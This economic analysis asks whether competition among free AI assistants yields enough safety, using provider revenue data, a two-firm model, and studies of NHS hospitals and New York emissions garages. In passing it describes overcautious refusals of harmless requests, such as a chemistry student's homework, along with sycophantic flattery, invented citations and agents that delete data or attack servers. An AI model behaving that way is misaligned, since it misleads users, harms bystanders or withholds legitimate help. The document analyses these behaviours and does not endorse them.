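# Safety as a dimension of quality in zero-price AI markets

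## How free AI services are paid for, and what safety means in them

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude, and most users pay no money for them. Economists call a market zero-price when users pay no money and the supplier earns from something else, such as advertising, data or later sales. Providers in such a market cannot win users from one another by cutting the price, so they compete on quality, which includes speed, accuracy, new features and an agreeable manner. Safety is also part of quality, at least where it protects the user, so one can ask whether competition supplies enough of it, as economists do for any other feature.

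Firms that offer free AI services may have too little incentive to make them safe. Users can easily see that one assistant is faster than another, but they cannot tell how hard its makers worked to stop it from helping a fraudster, and the fraudster's victim may never have used an assistant. But a firm that hopes to sell subscriptions or keep its advertisers has a reputation to protect. The balance between these pressures depends a good deal on where the firm's revenue comes from.

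### Why a firm charges nothing

Goods that cost the user nothing are much older than the internet. Broadcasters have long relied on advertising, shopping malls admit the public free and charge the shops, and in the standard example a firm gives away razors to sell blades. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) examined the digital versions in *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018), a background note for its competition and consumer committees. The note starts with the question of why a firm would supply anything without receiving money for it. Serving one more user online is cheap but seldom free, so the firm must expect something in return. This is especially true of AI, where every reply uses computing time.

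The OECD sorts firms' motives for offering free services into four groups. One is collecting data about users to improve the service, develop new products or sell the information. An AI provider can also train later models on its users' conversations, if its policies allow. Another is advertising, where the firm sells access to the attention its free service attracts. This access sells for a higher price online than in a newspaper because the firm can tailor the advertisement to the person.

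The third motive, building a customer base, covers several strategies. A firm may run a free trial, offer a basic version free and charge for a fuller one, or sell something that goes with the free product. It may also want to grow quickly because a rival has a similar product, or to look attractive to a potential buyer of the company. Paid fuller versions are easy to find in AI. For example, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, announces personal agents, available on the company's paid plans, that watch a user's bills and appointments and act without waiting for a request.

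The last group is altruism and other long-term aims. Programmers give away open-source software such as Linux partly out of conviction, and companies contribute to it because they use it themselves. The closest equivalent in AI is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. The OECD sets this group aside, and there is good reason to do the same for most of the safety questions below, because a developer that gives its model away outright need not show advertisements to the people who run it and does not see their conversations.

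### Where the money comes from now

ChatGPT is the largest case by far, and OpenAI has several of these motives. More than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At a press briefing in early December, the company said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that this is roughly one in twelve weekly users.

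The paying share has been rising, though less steeply than the headlines suggest. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and, counted separately, more than 9 million paying business users. Faisal notes that the December total includes both consumers and businesses, so it should be compared with about 59 million payers in February, not 50 million. On that basis, the number of payers grew by some 70 percent in nine months, and their share of weekly users rose from about one in fifteen to one in twelve.

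OpenAI began showing those people advertisements in February 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and by the company's count they could do so in 89 countries. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, up from 63 in September, but 63 plus 26 is 89.) The advertisements are labeled and appear beside the answers, and OpenAI maintains that they do not influence what the answers contain.

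Some ChatGPT subscribers also see advertisements, so they provide OpenAI with both money and attention. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company shows advertisements on its Free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, reported a company forecast of consumer subscriptions that rested largely on Go.

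OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that advertising revenue had reached a run rate of $1 billion a year. A run rate scales the revenue of a recent period up to twelve months, so OpenAI had not yet earned the full $1 billion. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* reports that in April OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026. To reach that, it would have needed to earn around six times the August rate for the rest of the year. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's revenue from all sources at a rate of $40 billion a year in July, which makes advertising about a fortieth of the total. Advertising brought in about a dollar a year for each of OpenAI's billion weekly users, although the figure must have been higher for users in the forty-odd countries that then had advertisements.

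For now, subscribers and business customers fund much of the free version of ChatGPT, and investors cover the rest. Business customers contribute more than subscribers. OpenAI said in spring 2026 that they accounted for over 40 percent of its revenue, and Sacra now puts their share above half.

Google, Anthropic and Meta each fund their assistants differently. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues compared seven assistants using app-store records from May 2023 to December 2025. In December 2025, ChatGPT had more than 390 million daily users on phones and brought in an average of about $9 a year per user, although by the paper's estimate over 90 percent never paid anything. Gemini had over 60 million daily users and brought in about 60 cents per user. Claude had only about 2.5 million but brought in almost $28 per user, because a far larger fraction of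 its users subscribe.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the 60 cents to Google's other business. The company earned over $260 billion from advertising in 2024, most of which depends on people continuing to search with Google. If Gemini keeps even a small fraction of searches from moving to ChatGPT, it pays for itself without selling any subscriptions. Anthropic has no such business and depends on people and companies that pay for Claude, so a free user of Claude is chiefly a possible subscriber. The figures are a year old, which is a long time in this market. They also leave out contracts with companies and all use of Gemini inside Google's search page and office software, so they understate what Anthropic earns and how many people Google reaches.

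Meta's position resembles Google's. It offers its assistant inside its own apps, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with the assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see elsewhere in its apps. The assistant can therefore bring in enough revenue to cover its costs without showing advertisements itself.

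These differences matter for safety because they determine what a provider loses when a free user leaves. Google might lose years of that user's searches. Anthropic loses only the chance to sell a subscription, and OpenAI loses that chance plus about a dollar of advertising revenue.

### What kind of exchange this is

The OECD records three answers to whether a user has bought anything when no money changes hands. The answer chosen determines where safety fits in.

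One view is that a free service involves no transaction between the firm and the user. On this view, the user of a search engine gives up nothing when the firm earns money from a query, just as a passer-by gives up nothing by glancing at a billboard. In an earlier OECD discussion, Wismer and Rasek warned against inventing a cost to consumers where advertisers are already paying for the product, since firms still compete for the advertisers' money as usual. The economist David Evans objected that zero is "just another number", because the firm must still decide how much to supply, and users, who usually spend some time and effort on the product, must still decide how much of it to use.

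Others hold that data and attention are the price. The European Commission came close to this view in its decision against Google over shopping results, observing that users help to fund the search engine by supplying data with each query. Kummer and Schulte found evidence of a trade between money and data, with cheaper mobile apps collecting more data about their users. Attention is also limited, so advertisements take something scarce from users. These points show that data and attention are valuable to the companies that receive them, but they show less about what users lose by giving them up, and a price is supposed to measure both.

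The remaining answer, which the OECD associates with the economist Keith Waehrer among others, treats data collection and advertising as features of the product. For most people, an assistant that interrupts with advertisements is worse, just as a slow one is, and one that keeps every conversation forever is worse for anyone who minds that. Firms in any market compete on more than price. When the price is zero, they compete on quality, and users gain or lose as quality changes.

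Safety needs to be treated as part of quality because the other two views miss a decline in it. Suppose a provider halves the time it spends testing a model for dangerous medical advice, but takes no more of its users' data or attention than before. The users have a worse product, yet the price has not risen on the price view, and nothing has changed on the view that there is no transaction. The quality view also allows for features that some people like and others dislike, whereas nobody likes paying a price. Waehrer cautions against counting data collection as a loss in every case, because firms often use the data to improve the service, and some people are glad of an advertisement that shows them something they wanted.

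The rest of this report therefore treats advertising, data collection and safety as features of quality. "Payment in attention" and "payment in data" refer only to what the provider receives, not to how much giving it harms the user.

One drawback of this view is that quality has no unit. A one-dollar price increase is the same amount for everybody, but an extra advertisement per conversation may bother one person a great deal and another not at all. Sometimes a firm provides a rough measure by selling a version without advertisements, since the extra charge shows what some users will pay to avoid them. ChatGPT seems to offer such a measure, with Go at $8 a month and the next plan up, Plus, at $20 without advertisements. But Plus also includes the personal agents, so nobody can say how much of the $12 difference pays for removing advertisements. Most kinds of safety lack even this rough a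 measure.

### Safety for the user and safety for everyone else

*User safety* is protection of the person using the service, for example from bad advice, flattery, dependence or misuse of their data. *Outside safety* is protection of people who are not the user, for example from fraud, cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. The distinction matters because only users choose among assistants. A provider that neglects its users may lose them, but a pensioner who receives a convincing fake bank letter written with its assistant cannot respond by switching to another provider.

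Within each kind there are things users can observe and things they cannot. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Users can observe it | Users cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|
| **User safety** | The assistant tells a person who describes chest pains to call an ambulance | The provider protects stored conversations from theft |
| **Outside safety** | The assistant refuses to write a message that impersonates a bank | The developer tests before release whether the model would help an attacker break into computers |

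The columns overlap. People who use two assistants side by side can compare their tone and caution, and everyone can learn of a data theft once newspapers report it. But the items in the right-hand column have practically no influence on a user deciding this week which assistant to open.

It is unclear whether AI providers will skimp on what users cannot see. The economists whom the OECD cites disagree about a similar case, the search engine. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that users cannot judge how a search engine works, so the firm can favor those who pay it in the results without anyone noticing. Ratliff and Rubinfeld doubt that a firm has much reason to let quality fall, particularly if this saves no money, because disappointed users search less and leave the firm with less attention to sell. The OECD replies that the risk of losing users protects quality only where users have alternatives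 and can tell that quality has fallen.

Safety work looks worse than search on both of those counts. It costs money, sometimes a great deal, so cutting it saves money, and in the right-hand column nobody notices the decline or is disappointed by it. Ratliff and Rubinfeld's argument is strongest in the upper left of the table, where a user who gets alarming advice can take offence and leave, and it is no use in the lower right. The lower left is odder, because the person who sees the safety feature work is the one it frustrates. A user who asks for the fake bank message and is refused learns only that another assistant might have written it.

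Alignment effort is work to make a model pursue what its users and developers intend, within limits that protect others. It belongs in both rows because an agent that misunderstands its instructions may delete its owner's photographs or attack a stranger's server. Users see some of the results, since a well-aligned assistant is generally more useful. But they cannot see how the model would behave in rare situations that don't come up in their own use, and much of the danger to outsiders lies in those situations.

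### More safety, or a different kind

Economists also distinguish *vertical* from *horizontal* quality, a distinction that bears on what competition can do. A feature is vertical if everyone prefers more of it, other things being equal, and horizontal if tastes differ. The OECD's example of vertical quality is data security, since everyone wants their records to be hard to steal. People may still disagree about what they would give up for it, and a firm with excellent security may have to sell more advertisements to fund it. The OECD's example of horizontal quality is privacy in the broader sense, because some people gladly tell a firm a great deal about themselves in return for a service that suits them, and others would rather not.

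Refusals can involve vertical or horizontal quality. An assistant's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is vertical quality, because fewer mistakes for the same degree of protection are better for every user with an honest purpose. Refusing to help a chemistry student because the homework mentions an explosive, for example, is a mistake that benefits none of these users. Where to draw the line is a matter of horizontal quality, because users can reasonably want different things. A crime novelist wants an assistant that will describe a poisoning in detail, while the parent of a twelve-year-old wants one that will not.

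A provider's refusal rate alone does not show how safe its model is or how much care the provider takes. A provider may refuse less often because its model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because it wants to attract novelists, or because it has stopped trying to block would-be poisoners. Providers can also set themselves apart by where they draw the line on refusals, much as the search engine DuckDuckGo did with privacy. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic strengthens its reputation among professionals by forgoing some uses of Claude to keep tighter limits on it. They add that nobody yet knows whether this attracts more customers than it repels.

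The novelist and the parent can both be happy if each finds a suitable assistant, but matching assistants to users doesn't account for outsiders. A user will be indifferent to an assistant's refusal to help with a break-in, or annoyed by it, while for the owner of the house the refusal is clearly vertical quality.

### Too little compared with what?

By the usual economic standard, a service has too little safety if another dollar spent on safety would bring more than a dollar's worth of benefit. Requiring zero harm would not be a useful standard, because a provider could meet it by switching the service off. The economic standard still leaves open whose benefit counts.

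Counting users alone, an improvement is worth what they would value it at if they understood it. The condition that they understand it is contentious. The OECD warns that competition analysis should keep to the features consumers indicate they care about, and not bring in those an analyst thinks they "should" care about. The warning is sound, because a writer who believes people ought to want stricter assistants can find fault with any market. But people can also value features that don't affect which assistant they choose. People don't pick an assistant for the locks on its data centre, though hardly anyone would be indifferent to having their medical questions stolen. The way to respect the warning is to look for evidence of what people choose when they know what they are getting, and to accept it even if they want less protection than experts do.

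Counting everyone raises the standard by the value of an improvement to people who are not users. The warning does not apply here, because the victims of a fraud are not consumers of the assistant that helped write the letter, and their losses do not depend on anyone's taste in assistants. A provider might give its users the protection they want and still fall far short of this wider standard. It might also do too much about some risks and too little about others, for example by annoying novelists daily with its restrictions while leaving its tests for cyberattacks half finished.

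If free assistants do fall short by one of these standards, the zero price need not be the cause. Charging $20 a month would not help users see how secure a data centre is or compensate the pensioner, and a provider that secures its servers mostly protects paying and free users alike. To attribute the shortfall to the price, one has to show that the same firm would take more care if it could charge the same people. The first question is therefore whether competition for users who pay nothing leaves providers spending less on safety than would be worthwhile, for the users themselves or for everyone. The second is how much of any shortfall would disappear if the service had a price.

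## How competition sets safety when the price is stuck at zero

A small economic model of two competing firms makes both questions easier to handle. The numbers in the model below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the AI market. Each cause of too little or too much safety has its own letter, so readers can see which causes a price would change.

### Two firms and a fixed number of users

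Suppose two firms offer free assistants and every user picks one. Tastes differ, so picture the users evenly spaced along a line with a firm at each end, each user preferring the nearer firm if all else is equal. Stickiness, t, is how much better one firm's assistant would have to be, in dollars a year, to win over a user at the other firm's end of the line. If t is $10, a user in the middle will switch to an assistant that is better by a cent a year, while a user at either end will switch only if the far firm's assistant is better by $10.

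Each firm chooses an amount of safety, s₁ or s₂, in units of what it is truly worth to one user in dollars a year. Users respond to only part of that worth. The visible share, f, is the part that affects their choice, so if f is 0.3, an improvement worth $1 counts for 30 cents when people pick an assistant. Firm 1 then attracts this fraction of all users:

share₁ = 1/2 + f(s₁ − s₂)/(2t)

Every user brings the firm a net revenue of m dollars a year. Safety costs the firm g·s²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last, and g measures how steeply the cost rises. The cost does not depend on the number of users, which suits work that a developer does once, before release. Firm 1's profit, averaged over all users in the market, is

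profit₁ = m × share₁ − g·s₁²/2

The firm adds safety until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit costs g·s₁ and wins a fraction f/(2t) of the users, each worth m. Setting the two equal gives the level that competition produces:

s∗ = mf/(2tg)

Firm 2 does the same sum and arrives at the same level, so in the end neither has gained any users from the other.

The best level for everyone is a different calculation. One more unit of safety at firm 1 is worth a dollar to each of its users, who are half of the total, and e dollars to outsiders for every dollar that users gain. That makes (1 + e)/2, against the same cost of g·s. The best level is therefore

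s° = (1 + e)/(2g)

and dividing one by the other leaves

s∗/s° = mf/[t(1 + e)]

Firms supply too little safety when this ratio is below 1 and too much when it is above 1. The ratio does not depend on the cost term g, because more expensive safety work reduces the amount firms supply and the amount worth supplying in the same proportion.

Suppose two firms split 100 users evenly. Let t be $10 and m $20, and assume users see the full value of safety (f = 1) and nobody else benefits (e = 0). If firm 1 makes its assistant safer by $1 per user, its original 50 users gain $50 in total. It also wins five users from firm 2, who bring it $100. Firm 1 will therefore pay up to $100 for an improvement worth $50, a ratio of 2, because the $100 it gains from the new users is a loss to its rival.

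Now suppose users see only 30 percent of the value and outsiders gain as much as users do (f = 0.3, e = 1). The same improvement wins one and a half users, worth $30, while its true value is $100, split equally between the firm's users and other people, so the ratio is 0.3.

In this model, supplying too much safety is a worse mistake than supplying too little. Cost rises with the square of the amount supplied, so firms that supply twice the best level spend four times as much and use up the entire net benefit. Firms that supply only 30% of the best level still deliver about half of the net benefit, because the cheapest improvements come first. This result assumes that each added unit of safety does as much good as the last, which poorly describes a protection that works only when complete.

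### Why the price stops at zero

So far the model has fixed the price at zero. If firms can also set a price, a firm with 50 of the hundred users that raises its price by $1 collects $50 more but loses five users, each worth m. The increase is profitable if m is below $10, and a price cut is profitable if m is above $10. In general, competition pushes m to equal t.

This result is the same whether the money comes from users or from advertisers. If advertising brings in $4 per user after the cost of serving them, each firm charges $6. If advertising brings in $20, each firm would like to charge minus $10, which means paying people to use its assistant.

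Firms can seldom charge a price below zero, because opportunists would take the payment without using the product. Choi and Jeon (2019) make this point in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints*, citing an older remark that people paid to take computers could use them for landfill. Exploiting an AI assistant would be even easier, since one person with a simple program could open a million accounts and collect on all of them. So the price stops at zero, and m stays at $20 instead of being competed down to $10. David Evans's remark that zero is "just another number" doesn't apply to these firms, because they can't set prices below it.

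When the price can move freely, m equals t and the ratio simplifies to f/(1 + e). When the price floor binds, the ratio is m/t times larger. The table compares the two cases, with t at $10 and m at $20 under the floor.

| Kind of safety | f | e | Ratio with the price stuck at zero | Ratio if the price could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible, benefits users only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half visible, benefits users only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
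| Partly visible, benefits outsiders equally | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Invisible | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

Economists have long known about the effect in the top row from airlines, whose fares the US government used to fix. When an airline earned more on each passenger than competition would have allowed, it couldn't cut the fare, so it spent the difference on attracting passengers in other ways.

On these assumptions, safety falls short because users see too little of its benefit and because outsiders receive some of it. Charging a price would change neither, so the zero price does not cause the shortfall. If anything, the price floor helps, because firms that cannot pay users have to compete for them on quality, and some of that effort goes into the safety users can see.

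The exception is a service that is free for some other reason. Suppose a user brings in only $5 and the firm would like to charge, but asking for card details would scare most people away. Then m is half of t, and the zero price is partly why the firm supplies so little safety. An easier way to pay would double both its earnings per user and the amount of safety it supplies.

How much of the extra revenue reaches users depends on f, the visible share of safety. In Choi and Jeon's analysis of the price floor, firms compete on price and each product's quality is given, so the floor leaves the better firm with profit that "cannot be competed away". In the two-firm model, firms can compete this profit away through safety, but only to the extent that users notice it. If g is 0.1, a firm spends $10 of each user's $20 on safety when safety is fully visible, and 90 cents when the visible share is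 0.3. The firm keeps the rest as profit or spends it on faster replies and other things that users do notice.

Firms also find ways around the zero-price floor. Choi and Jeon mainly study tying, where a company with a monopoly in one product sells it together with another that faces competition. A discount on the bundle works as a negative price for the free part. An AI provider could similarly add its assistant to a cheaper phone contract or office package. To the extent that such offers succeed, they bring m back down towards t, and firms compete through discounts instead of quality.

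### Revenue that has not arrived yet

For a free assistant, m is largely a guess about the future. ChatGPT's advertising brings in about a dollar a year per weekly user, and answering that user's questions may well cost more, so m could be negative on current revenue alone. A firm with a negative m would benefit from losing free users, but AI companies clearly want to keep theirs. Their estimate of m must therefore include money they hope to earn later.

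Suppose one free user in twelve eventually takes a $20-a-month subscription and keeps it for a year. An average free user is then worth $20, before the cost of serving them. Choi and Jeon show that this later revenue has the same effect as advertising revenue. If users find it hard to switch, a firm that wins one now earns profits from them later, but because prices can't go below zero, it can't use those profits to pay users to join.

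But safety spending is unstable when it depends on hopes of future subscriptions. If investors decide that one user in twenty-four will subscribe instead of one in twelve, m falls by half, and in the model so does safety, although the risks to users and outsiders have not changed.

The harder it will be for a user to leave next year, the more a firm will do to win that user now, and the less it needs to do to keep them afterwards. Competition therefore favors the kinds of safety that new users can see in their first week. Users can't tell how well an assistant protects them from harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on it, until after they have chosen.

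However, a company that expects ten years of revenue from its users has a lot to lose from a scandal, so it may guard against one even if users couldn't have told beforehand how careful it was. A single value of f doesn't capture this, because f describes how users choose when nothing has gone wrong. The company will be most careful about failures that the public would trace back to it, and less careful about harms like fake bank letters, since a pensioner who loses money to one will rarely know which assistant wrote it.

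### Whose wishes the firm follows

The visible share can also be negative. A person who wants a quick answer about mixing two medicines may dislike an assistant that insists they ask a pharmacist, even if the advice is sound. If f is −0.2, the formula gives a negative amount of safety. Since a firm can't provide less than zero, one interested only in profit would leave the protection out, and might spend money to remove it if training had produced it by accident.

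A higher m or a lower t normally raises safety, because each user is worth more or is easier to win. When f is negative, the protection repels users, so the same changes lower safety by increasing the revenue a firm loses if it keeps the protection. Stronger competition then reduces safety, and a firm whose users could not leave would lose less by being strict.

Protection that benefits only outsiders is an extreme case. Here f is undefined, because it is a share of the value to users and that value is zero, and e has no finite value. Competition for users gives a firm no reason to supply such protection, and a reason to drop it if it gets in users' way. A firm provides many kinds of safety at once, each with its own f and e, so it can easily spend too much on visible warnings and too little on testing whether its model could help someone attack a power station.

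Even perfectly informed users may not get the level of safety that is worth having. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1975 that a monopoly's price shows how much quality matters to customers on the verge of not buying, but not to those who would buy anyway. In a zero-price market, the corresponding customers are users on the verge of leaving, and a firm caters to their preferences even when most of its users want something else.

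Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, find the same gap in a setting that resembles AI more closely. Their seller pays once to develop a product and can then copy it, or make worse versions of it, at no extra cost. An AI developer does roughly this when it trains one large model and sells access to it in several plans. The best quality for society depends on what an improvement is worth to the average buyer. The monopolist instead considers what it is worth to the least keen buyer of the full version, because that buyer limits the price it can charge keener buyers. In their model, the monopolist's top quality is therefore always below the best level for society.

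Dependent users are the clearest example for AI. Suppose five users in a hundred rely on an assistant so heavily that they will not leave it. A protection against dependence would be worth $100 a year to each of them and nothing to the other 95, for a total of $500 a year. But nobody would switch assistants because of it, so the firm gains nothing by providing it, even if everyone fully understands what it does.

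With the price stuck at zero, captive users weaken a firm's incentive to offer a protection, even when all users value it equally. If 40 percent of users will never switch, a better assistant can win over only the other 60 percent, and every ratio in the table's zero-price column falls to 0.6 of its value. The last column does not change, because a firm that can set its price charges more when fewer users would leave, and the higher margin per user makes up for winning fewer. Spence's point also implies that if the users readiest to switch are anxious parents, a firm that follows their wishes will be stricter than its average user wants.

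### Where the model is too simple

Safety cannot rise without limit as stickiness disappears, although the formula seems to imply that it does. With f at 1, m at $20 and g at 0.1, two firms with a t below about $7 would spend more on safety than they earn, and one of them would have to stop.

Dall'Ara and Sartori examine competition in which users have no loyalty to any firm. Firms first invest in quality and then set prices. Any quality that a rival can match ends up free, so only the firm with the best product earns anything, and the others lose what they invested. Firms anticipate this and limit their investment, so the top quality is lower than a monopolist would choose, although more people receive the undamaged version. Some user loyalty seems necessary for any firm to recover the cost of safety work.

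The model also has a fixed number of users. A safer assistant might attract people who now avoid AI, which would raise the incentive to make assistants safer, and an irritating one might send people back to a search engine. Each user in the model picks one assistant. In practice, someone whose request is refused can take that request elsewhere and come back for everything else. The provider then loses much less than m, so it can refuse more often than the formula implies.

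A more serious omission is the effect of safety on m. Refusals and careful checks use computing time, and they may shorten the conversations where the firm shows advertisements. The question of who bears these costs is large enough to need separate treatment.

Finally, each kind of safety has a separate cost in the model, so doing more of one never leaves less for another. But real organizations have a limited number of good people, and a company that moves its best engineers to the features that users compare will probably take them away from work that users cannot see. English hospitals in the 1990s seem to have shifted their efforts in the same way.

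### Hospitals that compete for patients

Patients of England's National Health Service (NHS) pay nothing for hospital care, and governments have twice tried to make its hospitals compete. The first attempt, in 1991, separated the local authorities that bought care from the hospitals that provided it. Hospitals competed for the authorities' contracts, mainly on price, and little information was available about the quality of their care.

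Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, compared hospitals with many and few competitors through the 1990s, measuring quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. They found that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates, and concluded that hospitals had let quality fall where nobody measured it to improve the waiting times that everyone could see.

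The timing supports a link between hospital competition and higher death rates. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and actively discouraged it after 1997. *Competition and Quality* (2003), the working-paper version of the study, counted the rivals within half an hour's drive of each hospital and found that the gap in death rates between hospitals facing more and less competition was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths that went with competition more than cancelled the gains from better medical technology.

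Heart-attack patients arrive by ambulance and do not shop around. A hospital that neglects them loses no business, while one with long queues for planned operations may lose a contract. Care may therefore have improved overall even as heart-attack patients fared worse, as a summary of the working paper notes. Even then, how well competition protected patients would have depended on whether a hospital could lose their business.

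The hospital case fits the idea of a visible share very well, but it is a poor test of the price floor because prices could move, and buyers with little information about quality pressed for lower ones. The two-firm model also cannot produce a rise in deaths, because it has no common budget from which hospitals could take money to shorten queues.

The second attempt comes much closer. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose among at least five hospitals, and the government paid each hospital a fixed price per procedure. A hospital could earn more only by attracting more patients, which it could do only through better quality. The government also published waiting times and, later, death rates.

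Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the reform. The reform took effect across England at once, so they compared places where patients had several hospitals within reach with places where patients had few. They predicted each hospital's share of patients largely from the distances between patients and hospitals, because actual shares would partly reflect which hospitals were already good.

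After the reform, hospitals in markets that were 10 percent less concentrated had heart-attack death rates 2.46 percent lower. The average death rate was 13.2 percent, so this is a difference of a third of a percentage point, or roughly one fewer death a year at a hospital of average size. Spending did not rise. The researchers found no such effect when they compared 2001 with 2003, before the reform, which makes it less likely that city hospitals were already improving faster.

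Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, using the records of 433,325 heart-attack patients at 227 hospital sites between 2002 and 2008. Before 2006, death rates fell at about the same pace in more and less competitive areas. Afterwards, they fell faster where there was more competition, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard deviation in the researchers' measure of competition. Going from two equal hospitals to four would have made the fall 0.39 points a year faster.

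These results match the model's prediction that competition at a fixed price raises quality, though the effects are modest. Surprisingly, heart-attack patients benefited even though hospitals were competing for patients with planned operations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that competition improved the management of the whole hospital. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on waiting times, perhaps because an earlier government campaign had already cut them.

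Both teams compared local markets under one national policy, and neither could assign competition at random. Still, the contrast with the 1990s impressed Carol Propper, who studied both reforms. Medical Xpress (2010) quotes her urging the government to keep prices regulated because she feared hospitals would again compete on waiting times and ignore whatever was harder to measure.

The theory requires the fixed price to exceed the cost of treating one more patient, so that m is positive. Most studies of Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, find that competition at its fixed prices reduced deaths. Gowrisankaran and Town found the opposite for heart-attack patients in the Los Angeles area. Cooper and colleagues report that Gowrisankaran and Town attributed this to Medicare paying hospitals there too little for these patients. An AI firm that loses money on free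 users and no longer expects them to subscribe would be in the same position as those hospitals.

Free assistants resemble the reformed NHS in that the user pays nothing and the provider earns a roughly fixed amount per user. The main difference is that English patients choose with the help of a family doctor, who sends many people to the same few hospitals and sees how they get on. Cooper and colleagues think this is how competition could work even though patients seldom have the same operation twice. People choosing an assistant have no such adviser, although a company that buys AI for its staff may employ one.

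Hospitals may also be unusually good at turning general competence into safety, because a well-run ward is better for every patient in it. Some alignment work probably has a similar effect, since a well-aligned assistant is also more useful. But testing whether a model could help design a weapon does nothing for the ordinary user, and better management will not make it profitable. The hospital studies also provide little evidence about the safety of outsiders, because almost all the benefit of good treatment goes to the patient.

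### Garages that pass dirty cars

Vehicle emissions tests are nearly the reverse of hospital care. The owner wants the car to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where the owner takes the car. In the model, a strict test has a negative f and a large benefit to outsiders.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses the results of 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. They stood to earn most of their money from later repairs. The paper's example of a typical car, a 2006 Jeep, needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, about half of which was gross margin. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

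Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the cars' age, mileage and model. Since 93 percent of cars pass anyway, this means that about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed for each extra rival nearby.

Busy districts might have cars in better condition or better mechanics, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had an effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, which are easier to pass by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer. The effect almost disappeared for later models, which face a stricter rule against that trick.

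New garages responded most to competition. A nearby competitor raised the pass rate of an established garage by about 0.07 points and that of a newcomer by about 0.29. Forty percent of newcomers closed within a year, and because the fee was fixed they could not offer an introductory discount, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no detectable effect on how often their cars passed. This reverses Spence's argument, because garages protect the public better when their customers are unlikely to leave.

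The same pressure exists wherever an AI provider checks its users' requests to protect other people. Users can recognize a refusal as easily as drivers can recognize a failed test, and they can switch to a competitor more easily than drivers can go to another garage. The finding about newcomers probably carries over best, because a small developer with few users and no reputation to lose has more to gain if its assistant becomes known for agreeing to requests.

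The effect is probably not the same size for AI providers. Every owner of a failing car wants leniency, but very few people want help with fraud, and a provider loses almost nothing when those few leave. It could lose more by annoying honest users, as when it mistakenly turns away the chemistry student. A garage can also bend the rules for one customer in private, whereas a large AI company applies much the same policy to hundreds of millions of people, and journalists and researchers can test it.

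New York's garages broke the law even though the state inspected every one at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licenses that year. Most of an AI provider's decisions about refusals are legal either way, so it has less to fear from being lenient. Whether f is negative for refusals then depends on how ordinary users react to them, which researchers can measure by experiment.

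## What users can see of safety, and what they want

In the two-firm model, firms supply safety in proportion to f, the visible share. A protection can win users only if they can tell that an assistant has it and they want it. Users may want a provider to guard their conversations but never learn how well it does so, or they may understand a refusal and dislike it.

### When users find out

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. A *search* quality is clear before the purchase, like the color of a coat. An *experience* quality becomes clear in use, like the taste of a restaurant meal. A *credence* quality, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, may never become clear. The usual example is a car repair, after which the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

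*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies the idea of credence goods to AI. Users notice speed and interface design at once, but they may miss an invented citation in a fluent answer or a fault in a computer program that causes failures only in rare cases. The paper cites a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, which found that people can regard an algorithm's advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

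Users can judge some kinds of safety in an AI assistant more easily than others. Refusals are easy to judge because users see them as they happen and can read beforehand about which assistants are strict. Factual accuracy is an experience quality when users soon find out that an answer was wrong, as when code doesn't run, but a credence quality when they don't, as with advice on whether a mole needs a doctor. Resistance to misuse is a credence quality for almost everyone, because honest users never test it by asking for help with a break-in.

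Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than give them accurate answers or good advice, is harder to classify as visible or hidden. Users can notice flattery, but to notice that advice is biased, they would have to know what an impartial adviser would have said.

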